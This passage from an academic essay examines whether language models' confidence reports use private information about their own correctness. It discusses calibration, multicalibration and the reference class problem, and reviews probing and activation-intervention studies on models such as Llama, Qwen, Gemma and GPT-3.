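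Reconfidencing helped much less on other questions. For Mistral-7B's agreement scores on birth dates, the Brier score was 0.1025 after ordinary calibration and 0.1021 after reconfidencing. On open-ended questions, such as why the sky is blue, reconfidencing had no advantage.

These results show that the original confidence left out usable information about correctness, but not that this information was internal in the relevant sense. The tree used only the model's activations for the question, which may reveal little more than whom or what the question is about. An observer with a list of famous composers might form equally good groups.

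### Classes defined by the credence

Suppose we sort answers by the model's credence, C, and require only that reports match accuracy on average at each level:

E[R | C = c] = E[Y | C = c], for every level c.

If a model is more accurate at one level of credence than at another, its mean report must be higher at that level by the same amount. The model can meet this requirement with reports that are unrelated to its credence only if its accuracy is also unrelated to its credence.

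The topic-based policy fails the test. Three-quarters of the strong-state cases in the quiz are history questions, so its mean report in the strong state is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.675, while the model's accuracy there is 0.90. In the weak state, its mean report is 0.525 and the model's accuracy is 0.30. The reports rise with the credence because history questions put the model in the strong state more often, but they rise by only 0.15, while accuracy rises by 0.60. No other topic-based policy would pass, because averaging 0.90 in the strong state and 0.30 in the weak state would require reporting 0 on sport and 1.2 on history.

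The requirement forces reports to be statistically related to credence, but it doesn't require credence to cause the reports. In the version of the quiz where the topic determines the state, a policy that bases its reports on the topic would meet the requirement without using the state.

Because the requirement concerns averages, a poorly calibrated policy can also meet it. Suppose the mixture of states is the original one, but the success rate is 75% in the strong state and 45% in the weak one. A policy that reports 0.9 on history and 0.3 on sport then averages 0.75 in the strong state and 0.45 in the weak one, as required, because its overconfidence on history and underconfidence on sport cancel within each state. Yet the model is right on only 67.5% of the answers it reports at 0.9, and on 52.5% of those it reports at 0.3.

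### Multicalibration

We can rule out such cancellation by requiring calibration at every report level within every class. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, called this condition multicalibration. For a stated collection of groups, it requires that

E[Y | R = r, case in G] = r, for every group G in the collection and every report r the model gives in G.

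The groups may overlap. A question can belong to both the group of mathematics questions and the group that needs only high-school knowledge, and the reports have to be calibrated over each group.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues were concerned with fairness. They imagine a lender that assigns the same low probability of repayment to everyone in a disadvantaged community. If that number equals the community's actual repayment rate, it is calibrated over the community, but the members who would have repaid can't get loans. Multicalibration protects those members if they form one of the groups in the collection. The topic-based policy treats strong-state history answers in a similar way. It reports 0.75 for them because it groups them with less accurate history answers, although they are right 90% of the time.

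Whether multicalibration requires a model to use its credence depends on which groups are in the collection. If outside features define every group, the credence is unnecessary. A policy that reports the success rate for each set of features is calibrated within every such group, however many there are, because each case it reports at r has features for which the success rate is r.

The credence becomes necessary when the collection includes every combination of features and credence, such as history questions in the strong state. Within each combination, the mean report must then equal the accuracy:

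E[R | Z, C] = E[Y | Z, C] = Q.

Among cases with the same features, the mean report must therefore vary with the credence whenever Q does, which happens exactly when the information gap is positive. Grouping cases by credence alone, without the features, is enough to rule out the topic-based policy in the quiz, since 90% of the strong-state answers that it reports at 0.75 are right.

The standard algorithm for multicalibration finds the group and report level where the error matters most, moves those reports to the observed accuracy, and repeats. Detommaso and colleagues show that, apart from small rounding effects, these corrections can only lower the Brier score. If we apply the algorithm to the topic-based policy, with the two states as groups, it moves strong-state reports from 0.75 and 0.45 to 0.9, and weak-state reports from 0.75 and 0.45 to 0.3. These four corrections turn the topic-based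 policy into the state-based one and lower the Brier score from 0.2175 to 0.15. But the algorithm can make them only if somebody supplies the state of each case.

Detommaso and colleagues formed their groups by clustering numerical representations of the text and by asking the language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt, not by credence. An outside reader could answer such questions too, so calibration over these groups doesn't require a report to use anything private to the model. Finer groups would make the estimates of accuracy unreliable, because each group would contain fewer cases.

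An auditor who cannot see the model's states may still find classes that expose miscalibration by comparing two policies' reports. In the quiz, the state-based policy reports a higher number than the topic-based policy in exactly the strong-state cases. Over those cases, the state-based reports average 0.9 and the topic-based reports average 0.675, and the state-based average is closer to the observed accuracy. In general, if two policies' average reports over a class differ by some amount, at least one average must differ from the accuracy in that class by at least half that amount. With enough outcomes, the auditor can tell which.

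### Single questions and single answers

If we keep dividing the cases, each class eventually contains one question with one answer. Detommaso and colleagues note that correctness may then be settled, so that its "probability" is either 0 or 1. The only calibrated report for such a class is Y itself. Even the best state-based policy fails this test when it reports 0.9, because the answer is either right or wrong. Passing would require identifying which answers were wrong.

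Hébert-Johnson and colleagues don't require calibration over every possible subgroup, because that would essentially require perfect predictions, which nobody can learn from a limited sample. In one of their examples, a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in a city, and it rains on eight of them. The forecast was too high for the two dry days, but nobody could have picked out those days beforehand. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore require calibration only over groups that a specified kind of computation can identify from the data about each case.

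A slightly coarser class contains one question and all the answers the model would give to it. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer in nine of ten samples and a different wrong answer in the tenth. Agreement across samples suggests a credence of 0.9 in the usual answer. The model's accuracy on the question is 0, so a developer who labels each question with the model's accuracy on it would train the model to report 0. That report would be perfectly calibrated for this question but 0.9 below the credence.

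The two numbers differ so much because they belong to different reference classes. Suppose there are 100 questions on which the model gives its usual answer in nine of ten samples. The usual answer is right on 80 of them and is a popular misconception on the other 20. If nothing in the model's state distinguishes the misconceptions, the best it can do is report 0.8 for all 100 usual answers, which is too low for the right answers and too high for the misconceptions.

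Training on single outcomes would also lead to a report of 0.8, provided the model didn't memorize the questions, because 80 of the 100 labels would be 1 and the rest 0. Labels based on finer distinctions than the model can make therefore add noise but don't change the best report. Labels that are too coarse change it because they train the model to ignore distinctions it could make.

A label for a question's overall accuracy can be too fine, because it separates questions that look alike to the model, and too coarse, because it gives the same number to the model's usual answer and to a rare one. Under ConfTuner's theorem, for example, "Canberra" and "Sydney" get the same number.

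A calibrated confidence report therefore matches the model's credence only when each reference class contains the cases that the model cannot tell apart. The credence must also be accurate, which the overconfident quiz model's was not.

### The reference class problem

The answer "10 × 10 = 100" belongs both to the class of two-digit multiplications, many of which GPT-3 gets wrong, and to the class of multiplications by ten, which are presumably much easier. Neither class contains the other, and each suggests a different confidence. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) discusses a version in which we can classify a proposition in several ways, and its probability changes with the classification.

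Many philosophers have treated this as an objection to frequentism, the view that probabilities are frequencies within a class. Hájek argues that other accounts of probability have the problem too, including those that treat probabilities as degrees of belief. He proposes treating conditional probability as basic. An answer then has no unconditional probability of being right, only a probability given that the question is a two-digit multiplication, or given that it is a multiplication by ten. These probabilities can differ without contradicting each other. But Hájek concedes that a practical problem remains, since someone who has to act still needs to know which one to use.

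A common reply is that the forecaster's total evidence determines the reference class. A forecaster who knows that a question is both a two-digit multiplication and a multiplication by ten should use both facts, along with everything else they know. This works well in the quiz, where the model's evidence is the topic and its state. The reference class is then all the cases with the same topic and state, and the right report is Q.

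The reply is less helpful when the evidence itself is in dispute. Devanesan (2023) makes a related point about medicine in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*. Jonathan Fuller had proposed that doctors should interpret probabilities as credences about individual patients. Devanesan objects that this misidentifies the problem, because the difficult part is deciding which objective considerations to rely on.

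It isn't obvious what counts as a language model's evidence. If we count all the text that the model has processed, the reference class shrinks to a single case, where the only calibrated reports are 0 and 1. Counting the full pattern of activations has nearly the same effect, because few other cases would share it. Calibration relative to total evidence in this sense therefore requires knowledge that the model lacks.

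The requirement becomes far too easy to meet if we instead count as evidence only the information that influences the report. If a model's reports depend only on topic, then the topic is its only evidence, and 0.75 is the right report for every history question. A model that ignored its internal state would still use all of its evidence by definition, because that state would not count as evidence.

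A workable boundary lies somewhere between the two and includes only the information that the model could use. What it could use depends on what we allow it to do. For example, Kumaran and colleagues found information about correctness in activations that had no effect on the report, and a different training method might have made that information usable. A model might also recall more facts if it reasons for several pages before it reports than if it reports immediately.

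Following Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' restriction, we could make the boundary definite by choosing a family of computations, such as simple probes on the activations at the end of the answer, and requiring calibration over every sufficiently large class that a member of the family can identify. The requirement would then be precise and testable, though a more powerful family would impose a stricter standard. The requirement would exceed what a feature-based policy can deliver only if the activations contain information about correctness that an observer could not get from the question and answer.

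## Whether models hold extra information about their own correctness

Researchers test whether a model's activations contain extra information about its correctness by training two predictors of its errors, one with access to the activations and one without, and comparing them. The result depends on how capable the second predictor is. A predictor given only each question's topic is easy to outperform, but another language model is harder because it can read the question closely and may be able to answer it.

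### Predicting errors from the question alone

In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) measured how well a small separate model can predict a language model's errors from the question text alone. They asked Llama-3-8B factual questions and recorded which ones it got right. They then used a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters to turn each question into a list of numbers, and trained a classifier on those numbers to predict Llama's errors. They assume the encoder captures only general properties of the question, such as its domain, because it is too small to know many facts. Across six datasets, the classifier's AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83.

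A probe on Llama's own hidden state did better than the encoder, but often only slightly. On ParaRel, a collection of factual prompts about things like a person's field of work, the probe had an AUROC of 0.888 and the encoder 0.826. Chance is 0.5, so the question alone accounts for 0.326 of the probe's 0.388 advantage over chance, leaving 0.062. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama, the gap between the two was only 0.029.

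The difference between the predictors grew when Seo and colleagues tested them on domains absent from their training data. The encoder's AUROC fell to 0.576 and the probe's to 0.703, which doubled the difference to about 0.128. An outsider like the encoder has no record of Llama's success rate on a new domain, while the probe can still use some of what it learned on other domains.

Seo and colleagues interpret the remainder as the model's self-awareness. This assumes that the AUROC from information about the question and the AUROC from information about the model add up to the total, which need not be true. In the quiz, the state-based policy has an AUROC of 0.8125 and the topic-based policy has an AUROC of 0.6563. The difference is 0.156, although the state-based policy is 0.3125 above chance. The difference is smaller because the topic gives some information about the state, and subtraction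 attributes all of that shared information to the topic.

This objection matters if we want to know how much we can learn from the state alone. But the information gap also excludes the overlap, so subtraction is the right way to calculate it. AUROC is the wrong unit, though, because the parts add up exactly only for proper scores. The baseline may also be too weak. A better reader might use features of the question that the small encoder missed, so some of the 0.062 could still be public information.

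### Recall and truth

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that a model's hidden states mainly show whether it is recalling something about the subject of a question. They had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete factual sentences, then divided the wrong completions into two kinds. For each wrong completion, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to later words and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for right answers, they called the error "associated".

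For example, a model might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because it strongly associates Obama with Chicago. The same association would give the right answer to a question about where he studied. If the model has no information about a person named Brenda Johnston and guesses that she was born in Portland, the error is "unassociated".

The table shows how well three signals separated each kind of error from right answers in Llama-3-8B. The researchers measured popularity by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page.

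| Signal | AUROC, unassociated errors | AUROC, associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views, which anyone can look up, detect unassociated errors almost as well as the probe does. They are useless for associated errors, which the probe still detects weakly. The probe's lead is therefore larger on associated errors (0.21, compared with 0.06 on unassociated errors), even though the probe itself performs much worse on them. But page views measure only popularity, and an observer who also knew which relations Llama tends to confuse, such as birthplace and place of study, might match the probe.

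A state that reflects recall still carries information about correctness. Llama gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. A constant report of 0.285, its overall success rate, would have a Brier score of 0.204. A predictor that could pick out every unassociated error, but could not distinguish associated errors from right answers, would report 0 for the unassociated errors and 0.71 for everything else. Its Brier score would be 0.082. Most of the possible improvement therefore comes from identifying when the model has nothing to recall. Page views suggest that an outsider could achieve much of this improvement too.

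Cheang and colleagues found that the hidden states for right answers and associated errors overlap largely but not completely, which fits the probe's AUROC of 0.69.

### Models that predict each other

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, used a much stronger outsider. They collected several language models' answers to MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and had another model grade them against the answer key. They then trained models to predict whether a given model's answer was right, using the probability a predictor gave to the word "yes" as its confidence. The test applies Song and colleagues' standard for self-reports to correctness, so a model with private information should predict whether its own answers are right better than an outsider can.

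The test had two forms. In one, the predictor received the question and the target model's full response. In the other, it received only the question and had to predict whether the target would answer correctly. The second form is fairer to the weaker model, because in the first, a predictor that can answer the question correctly can check the response against its own answer. The table gives the results for two models of similar size.

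| Predictor and target | Question only: accuracy, AUROC | Question and response: accuracy, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B predicts itself | 83.1%, 0.763 | 84.6%, 0.838 |
| Llama3-70B predicts Qwen | 82.8%, 0.732 | 84.4%, 0.784 |
| Llama3-70B predicts itself | 77.6%, 0.747 | 80.7%, 0.788 |
| Qwen2.5-72B predicts Llama | 78.2%, 0.753 | 84.4%, 0.875 |

Llama predicted its own results from the question with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's results with 78.2% accuracy. These figures are weak evidence for any conclusion, because Llama gets 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so predicting a correct answer every time would be about as accurate as either model.

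The AUROC figures are more informative. When the predictors saw the response, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did, by 0.087. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it gets 83.5% of the exam right. Without the response, Qwen's lead over Llama was only 0.006 in predicting Llama's correctness but 0.031 in predicting its own. If Qwen were just a better predictor, we might expect the two leads to be equal, so the difference of 0.025 could reflect a little self-knowledge. It could also be chance, because the test had about 3,500 questions, which gives each AUROC a standard error of about 0.01, and when the predictors saw the response, Qwen's lead was larger in predicting Llama than in predicting itself.

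Results for smaller models support the same conclusion. In a test without training, each of five models predicted whether its own answers and those of the other four were correct. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor for every model, and its lowest AUROC, 0.794, was for its own answers. It predicted the correctness of Gemma3-4B's answers with an AUROC of 0.822, compared with 0.587 for Gemma3-4B itself.

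Records of past performance helped a predictor more than being the same model as its target did. Xiao and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models, and eight other copies on one model's record each, with the same total amount of data and training. The shared predictor was more accurate for all eight targets, averaging 82.9% against 80.7%. It was even better at predicting whether Qwen3-8B's own answers were correct than the copy trained only on those answers, with an AUROC of 0.867 against 0.835.

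Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little self-knowledge that helps predict their correctness, and that predicting correctness is a general skill models learn from past results. The experiments support the claim that a model's own judgment is no better than a good outsider's. They give less support to the claim that the model's judgment adds nothing to the outsider's, which would have to be true for the information gap to be zero.

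In the version of the quiz with familiar and unfamiliar names, an outsider who knew the topic and could estimate familiarity from public sources would score 0.151, almost the same as the 0.150 of a policy based on the credence. Combining the outsider's information with the credence gives 0.13, which improves the outsider's score by 0.021. To measure this improvement in real models, researchers would have to give one predictor both kinds of information and compare it with a predictor that has only the outsider's.

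Comparisons with a more knowledgeable outsider are also hard to interpret. An expert who knew every right answer could report 0 or 1 for each of a model's answers and never be wrong. No internal state could improve on that, so the information gap relative to this expert would be zero for every model. But the model can't report this way because it lacks the expert's knowledge. When Qwen predicts Llama's errors because it has more knowledge than Llama, that doesn't show Llama could report confidence equally well without using its own uncertainty.

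Models that show no advantage in judging their own correctness may still have one in other kinds of self-knowledge. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that a model's explanations of its own answers helped observers predict its behavior in similar cases more than other models' explanations did.

### When models agree

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue that comparisons between models can hide self-knowledge because different models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. They trained probes on hidden states from Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly. For each target, one probe used the target's own state at the end of the question, and others used the states of different models that had read the same question. Three datasets tested factual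 recall (Mintaka, TriviaQA, and HotpotQA without its supporting documents), and two tested mathematics (MATH and GSM1K).

On the full test sets, the target model's own state had no reliable advantage over outside probes in predicting whether the target's answers were correct. Gemma's state did slightly better than the best outside probe at predicting Gemma's correctness on factual questions, but it was also usually the best outside source for predicting the other two models' correctness. Its advantage therefore seems to come from a generally richer representation of the question.

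Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. Suppose a probe on Llama's state predicted perfectly when Llama would be right. Its predictions would also be correct for Gemma on about 80% of the factual questions, without using anything from Gemma's state. Llama's private information about itself would substitute for Gemma's, so a probe on Llama's state could predict Gemma's correctness as well as a probe on Gemma's own state, even if both models had plenty of private information.

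Ashuach and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on only those questions where one model was right and the other wrong. They trained the probes on all questions and used the disagreements only for testing. If they had trained on the disagreements alone, the two models' labels would have been exact opposites, and an outside probe could have learned to detect when its own model was right and then predicted that the target was wrong.

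The table shows the AUROC advantage of the target's own state over the best outside probe, averaged over layers. The outside models include a larger one, Qwen-3-32B.

| Target model | All factual questions | Factual questions where models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.017 to 0.021 | 0.023 to 0.034 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.012 to 0.002 | 0.018 to 0.032 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.010 to −0.005 | 0.015 to 0.016 |

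Ashuach and colleagues put the advantage on disagreements at about 5%, meaning that the target's own probe closes about 5% of the gap between the outside probe's AUROC and a perfect one. The advantage was statistically significant in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset in the main analysis, and in seven of the nine with the larger outsider. In the layers where the probes worked best, it ranged from 0.030 to 0.081.

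Absolute performance was poor. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the advantage of 0.034 was 6.8% of the gap between the outside probe's score and a perfect one, which implies an AUROC of about 0.50 for the outside probe and 0.53 for Gemma's own. If right and wrong answers were equally common and the probe's outputs for each followed bell curves of equal width, a recalibrated probe with an AUROC of 0.53 would improve the Brier score by less than 0.001 over reporting the same confidence for every answer.

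Restricting the comparison to disagreements can also put the outside probes at a disadvantage. On these questions, Gemma is right exactly when Llama is wrong. If a probe on Llama's state had learned to treat signs of Llama's success as signs of Gemma's, those signs would now predict the opposite of the truth and lower its AUROC. Gemma's own probe could then score higher without using any private information about Gemma. This explanation still requires Llama's state to reveal something about Llama's success that Gemma's does not, so it leaves room for model-specific information. But the size of the advantage doesn't measure how much each model's state reveals about its own correctness.

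Ashuach and colleagues consider another explanation, that disagreements are harder questions and a model's own state has an advantage on hard questions. They reply that greater difficulty should hurt both probes equally, but the outside probes lost more. But the outside probes would also lose more if a clue had reversed its direction.

The layer-by-layer results are better evidence for a link with memory. On factual questions, the advantage was near zero in early layers, became positive around layers 10 to 15, and generally grew after that. This fits the idea that each model's state comes to reflect whether it has retrieved the fact, which depends on what that model learned.

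The target's own state had no advantage on mathematics, even where the models disagreed. For MATH, the differences were between −0.011 and −0.004. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that a problem's difficulty lies in its structure, which any capable model can recognize. But their probes used the state at the end of the question, before the model had written any of its solution. A model that gets stuck halfway through a calculation might well have information about its error by then, and it would normally report its confidence after that point.

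It does not matter for the information gap whether an outside probe succeeds through features of the question or through the other model's memory, because an observer who can run the other model has access to both. But such an observer has far more information than topic, format and wording. So even if a probe on another model's hidden state does as well as a probe on the model's own, the information gap can still be large relative to a policy that uses only those plain features.

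### From ranking to score

None of these comparisons measures the information gap in units of a proper score. Accuracy depends only on whether a prediction is above or below 50%, so a report of 0.6 counts the same as a report of 0.9. AUROC depends only on the order of the reports. In the quiz, a policy that reports 0.51 in the strong state and 0.50 in the weak one has the same AUROC as one that reports 0.9 and 0.3, but their Brier scores are 0.246 and 0.150.

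Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) come closer with an experiment on images in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model simple visual choices, such as which of two patches had the higher contrast, and controlled the difficulty by changing how much the patches differed. They measured internal confidence as the difference between the scores the model gave its two possible answers.

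In the contrast task, difficulty alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.864, the model's internal confidence alone with 0.907, and both together with 0.926. Unlike the contests between models, this design tests what the internal signal adds to an outside feature. The researchers also used a likelihood-ratio test to compare the total log score of a predictor that uses difficulty alone with that of one that uses both. Using both improved the score, and the improvement was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 10⁻¹⁰⁰). Because the test pools all the trials, either a large gap or a small gap over many trials could produce such a small p-value, so the result shows that the gap in log score is positive but not how large it is.

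The experiment also establishes this information gap only for an observer who knows nothing about an image except its difficulty, as the experimenters defined it. Images with the same difficulty differed in their random noise and in the exact position of the patches. The model always gives the same scores to the same image, so all the variation in its confidence at a fixed difficulty came from these visible differences. A better-informed observer would face a smaller gap, and one who had studied how the noise affected this model could in principle predict its errors without looking inside it.

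Even a precise estimate of the average gap could mislead, because private information may matter on only a few questions. Suppose one question in twenty is like those in the original quiz, and on the rest the internal state adds nothing to the outside features. The average gap would then be 0.0675/20, or about 0.003, and a test of a few hundred questions would probably miss it. But on the questions where the state matters, a model that ignored it would give reports that differ from the best ones by 0.15 or 0.45.

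## What stated confidence depends on in actual models

A model can hold information about its own correctness and still give confidence reports that don't depend on it. Its score on a single set of questions often can't show whether the reports depend on that information, because a feature-based policy may score equally well. Researchers can learn more by changing the mix of questions, changing the model's internal state while the text stays the same, or changing what the model knows.

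### Separating policies that score alike

In the version of the quiz where the topic determines the state, the topic-based and state-based policies both report 0.9 for history and 0.3 for sport. Suppose we add history questions so obscure that the model is in the weak state on all of them. On these questions, the topic-based policy still reports 0.9 and has a Brier score of 0.57, while the state-based policy reports 0.3 and has a score of 0.21.

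Changing the mix of questions rules out a feature as the basis for reported confidence only if the feature and the model's internal state no longer vary together on the new questions. A policy based on how famous each subject is would also report low confidence on the obscure questions, without using the state. A policy that does use the state could also do badly on a new mix if a strong state were a worse guide to correctness there.

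Experimenters can change the internal state directly by copying activations from one run of the model into another (patching), adding a fixed vector to the activations (steering), or preventing one position in the text from attending to another (attention blocking). If the report changes while the question and answer stay the same, it depends causally on whatever the intervention altered.

However, that may not be the model's uncertainty, because a network that follows the topic-based policy must also represent the topic in its activations. In the original quiz, copying those activations from a sport question into a history question would lower the report from 0.75 to 0.45, even though the policy ignores the state. The swap separates the two policies only if both questions have the same outside features. Copying from a weak history question into a strong one would leave the topic-based report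 at 0.75 but lower the state-based report from 0.9 to 0.3. A swap with no effect is also hard to interpret, because the network may hold a second copy of the signal elsewhere.

We could train the quiz model on many facts about sport, without any examples of confidence reports, until most sport questions put it in the strong state. A state-based policy would then report 0.9 on most of them, while a topic-based policy would keep reporting 0.45. This test is imperfect because training changes the whole network and might also change the reporting policy.

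Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran a test of this kind in *Looking Inward*, but on predictions of behavior rather than confidence. They trained models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts. Each model predicted its own behavior better than a second model trained on that same behavior did. When the researchers changed a model's behavior with further training, its predictions followed the new behavior. A model that had only memorized facts about its old behavior would have kept predicting the old behavior. The method worked on simple tasks but not on more complex ones.

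In the nearest experiment on confidence, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* changed the evidence in the prompts of a forecasting model with 8 billion parameters. It removed news articles one at a time, and the stated probability moved by more than 0.05 in 460 of 1,303 removals. It also inserted a fabricated article into 489 prompts. Across all these changes, the output of a probe trained to predict correctness moved in the same direction as the stated probability 84% of the time. The reports clearly respond to the model's evidence, but a feature-based policy could respond in the same way because the changes are visible in the prompt.

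### GPT-3's reports on arithmetic

Lin and colleagues ran an early and influential experiment with a changed mix of questions. They trained the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters) to state its confidence in its answers to addition and subtraction problems, using the average-accuracy labels described earlier. They then tested it on two unfamiliar sets of questions. "Multiply-divide" covers multiplication, division, remainders and percentages. "Multi-answer" contains questions with many right answers, such as "Name any prime number smaller than 100?"

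GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on the problem types used for training and 65% on the multi-answer types. A model that repeated the average confidence it had learned in training would therefore report far too little confidence on the multi-answer types.

The table gives Brier scores on both test sets. The constant is the single report that scored best on the training problems.

| Source of confidence | Multi-answer | Multiply-divide |
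|---|---|---|
| Trained reports, in numbers | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Trained reports, in words | 0.290 | 0.127 |
| Trained probability of the word "True" | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| Token probability of the answer, untrained | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| Constant | 0.341 | 0.153 |
| Hand-made difficulty features | 0.297 | 0.177 |
| Probe on text embeddings | 0.312 | 0.140 |

Lin and colleagues report different scores for the trained model in two of their tables because they trained two versions. One stated percentages, and the other chose among five names, each standing for a band of probability. They used arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" because these worked slightly better than "low" and "high". Their comparison with the constant and the token probabilities uses the percentage version. The scores in their comparison with the difficulty features and the probe match those that an appendix gives for the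 name version.

The comparisons depend on which version is used. The word version outperforms the difficulty features by only 0.007 on multi-answer questions, compared with 0.077 for the number version. The word version also outperforms the probe on both sets, but the number version does worse than the probe on multiplication and division.

The constant is also a weaker baseline than it looks. On the multi-answer set, it was 0.311 below GPT-3's actual accuracy, which adds 0.311², or about 0.097, to its Brier score. A constant equal to the actual accuracy would have scored about 0.244, slightly worse than the number version's 0.220 but better than the word version's 0.290. A model could therefore have gained most of the number version's lead over the constant by reporting higher confidence on every multi-answer question, without separating right answers from wrong ones. On multiplication and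 division, the best constant would have scored about 0.146, which beats the number version but not the word version.

Another experiment gives better evidence of refinement. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 on multiplication and division and tested it on addition and subtraction. The number version scored 0.170 and the word version 0.164, both better than the roughly 0.194 that the best constant would have scored. But on multi-answer questions, the number version scored 0.363 after the same training, far worse than the best constant. Labels above 50% had been rare in training, and the researchers suspect that GPT-3 states only percentages that appeared there.

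Lin and colleagues then considered what GPT-3 had learned to use in its reports. They rejected the idea that it was simply putting its token probabilities into words, since the reports and token probabilities did well on different types of problem. The multiplication and division results support this conclusion. On those problems, the untrained token probability scored 0.104, better than either version of the reports, so GPT-3's outputs contained information about correctness that its reports left out.

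They also rejected the idea that GPT-3 had learned simple rules about difficulty, after comparing it with a logistic regression on the number of digits, the operation and the number format. But the regression's training set contained no multiplication, so it could not learn how often GPT-3 gets multiplication wrong. GPT-3 had been trained on a great deal of text about arithmetic and may have represented multiplication as harder than addition. A feature-based policy that used this knowledge could beat the regression without using GPT-3's uncertainty about any particular answer.

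The researchers' own explanation is that GPT-3 uses features it already had before the training. The best evidence is that with 50 labeled examples in the prompt and none of this training, GPT-3's reports were almost as well calibrated as after training on more than 2,500 examples. Fifty examples cover only a small fraction of the tasks and difficulty levels, so GPT-3 is unlikely to have learned new features from them that work on unfamiliar problems.

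The probe is weaker evidence because it used embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text) from a different GPT-3 model, one tuned to compare texts. Its success shows that a good representation of the question and answer carries information about correctness, but it does not show what was in the state of the model that gave the reports.

Lin and colleagues call this evidence tentative but say it supports their claim that GPT-3 expresses its own uncertainty and so exhibits honesty. Their evidence that the features existed before training is fairly strong, but there is much less support for the claim that these features represent uncertainty about GPT-3's own answers. A representation of how hard a problem looks would also exist before training and carry over to new problems. To tell the two apart, we would need to know whether GPT-3 reports different confidence in two problems with the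 same operation, number of digits and format when it is more likely to get one of them right. We can't learn this from scores for whole test sets.

The labels did not train GPT-3 to distinguish between problems of the same type, since all of those problems had the same label. The researchers stopped training early, after about 2,700 examples, when the error against individual outcomes had stopped falling but the error against the labels had not. Further training would have brought the reports closer to the average for each type without making them more accurate for individual answers. The reports they tested may therefore have varied within a type, even though the labels did not.

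### A signal stored after the answer

Researchers can now intervene on the activations of open models. Kumaran and colleagues studied Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, which had no special training in stating confidence. Besides the swap described earlier, they ran several experiments to test whether the model computes its confidence from the question and answer only when asked, or computes it as it finishes the answer and stores the result.

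Their prompt contained the question, the answer, a line break and then the request for a confidence report. A language model processes each position using only the text up to that point, so the activations at the line break can't depend on the request that follows. Steering at the line break nevertheless raised or lowered the reported confidence, while steering one position later had no effect. Steering worked best in layers 21 to 25 at the line break and in layers 30 to 35 at the colon just before the report. This order suggests that the network forms a confidence signal at the line break and later moves it to where it writes the report.

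Patching gave a similar result. When the researchers replaced the representation of the answer with an average over other answers, the reports fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought back part of the original confidence, and restoring them at the final colon alone brought back nearly all of it. The recovery at the colon is less informative, because the network computes the first word of the report directly from the activations there.

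The researchers traced the route between the two positions by blocking attention. With a short prompt, blocking attention from the final colon to the line break changed about 21% of reports. Blocking attention from the colon to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than in a control condition. With a longer prompt, neither block had a clear effect, perhaps because the signal could pass through the many words in between.

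These experiments are good evidence against a policy that rereads the question when asked for its confidence and looks up a number for that type of question. They don't rule out a policy that classifies the question just after the answer and stores the result. The swap doesn't rule this out either, because it used cases chosen by their level of confidence, and questions that produce low confidence are probably harder or more obscure. A control swapped activations between cases with the same level of confidence and did not move the reports in the same way, but such cases are likely to be similar in difficulty too. A stricter swap would use questions that match in topic and difficulty but differ in confidence.

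Kumaran and colleagues believe the stored signal is an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Six measures of token probability together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38% in one late layer. Intervening at the position that produces the first word of the answer had no effect on the report, so the signal seems to be more than a summary of token probabilities. But token probability was the only baseline in this comparison, so some of the extra 28 points could come from outside features, such as the topic of the question or the fame of its subject.

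The stored signal played the same role in Qwen 2.5 7B, and also in Gemma on mathematics and multiple-choice exam questions. The patching and swap results held in Magistral Small too, which reasons at length before it answers. Disrupting the signal only at the line break had little effect in Magistral, because the reasoning text carried further copies of it.

### Accuracy signals that reports leave out

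Gemma's confidence reports separated right from wrong trivia answers with an AUROC of 0.71, while its token probabilities did slightly better, at 0.75. Reports can therefore depend on an internal signal that isn't the model's best available predictor of correctness.

Miao and Ungar examined this difference in Qwen2.5-7B. They fitted one formula to predict the model's accuracy from its activations and another to predict its stated confidence. The weights of each formula define a direction in the space of activations. The cosine between the two directions was below 0.04 in every layer, where 1 would mean that they coincide and 0 that they are perpendicular. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs for accurate reports but doesn't use it when stating its confidence.

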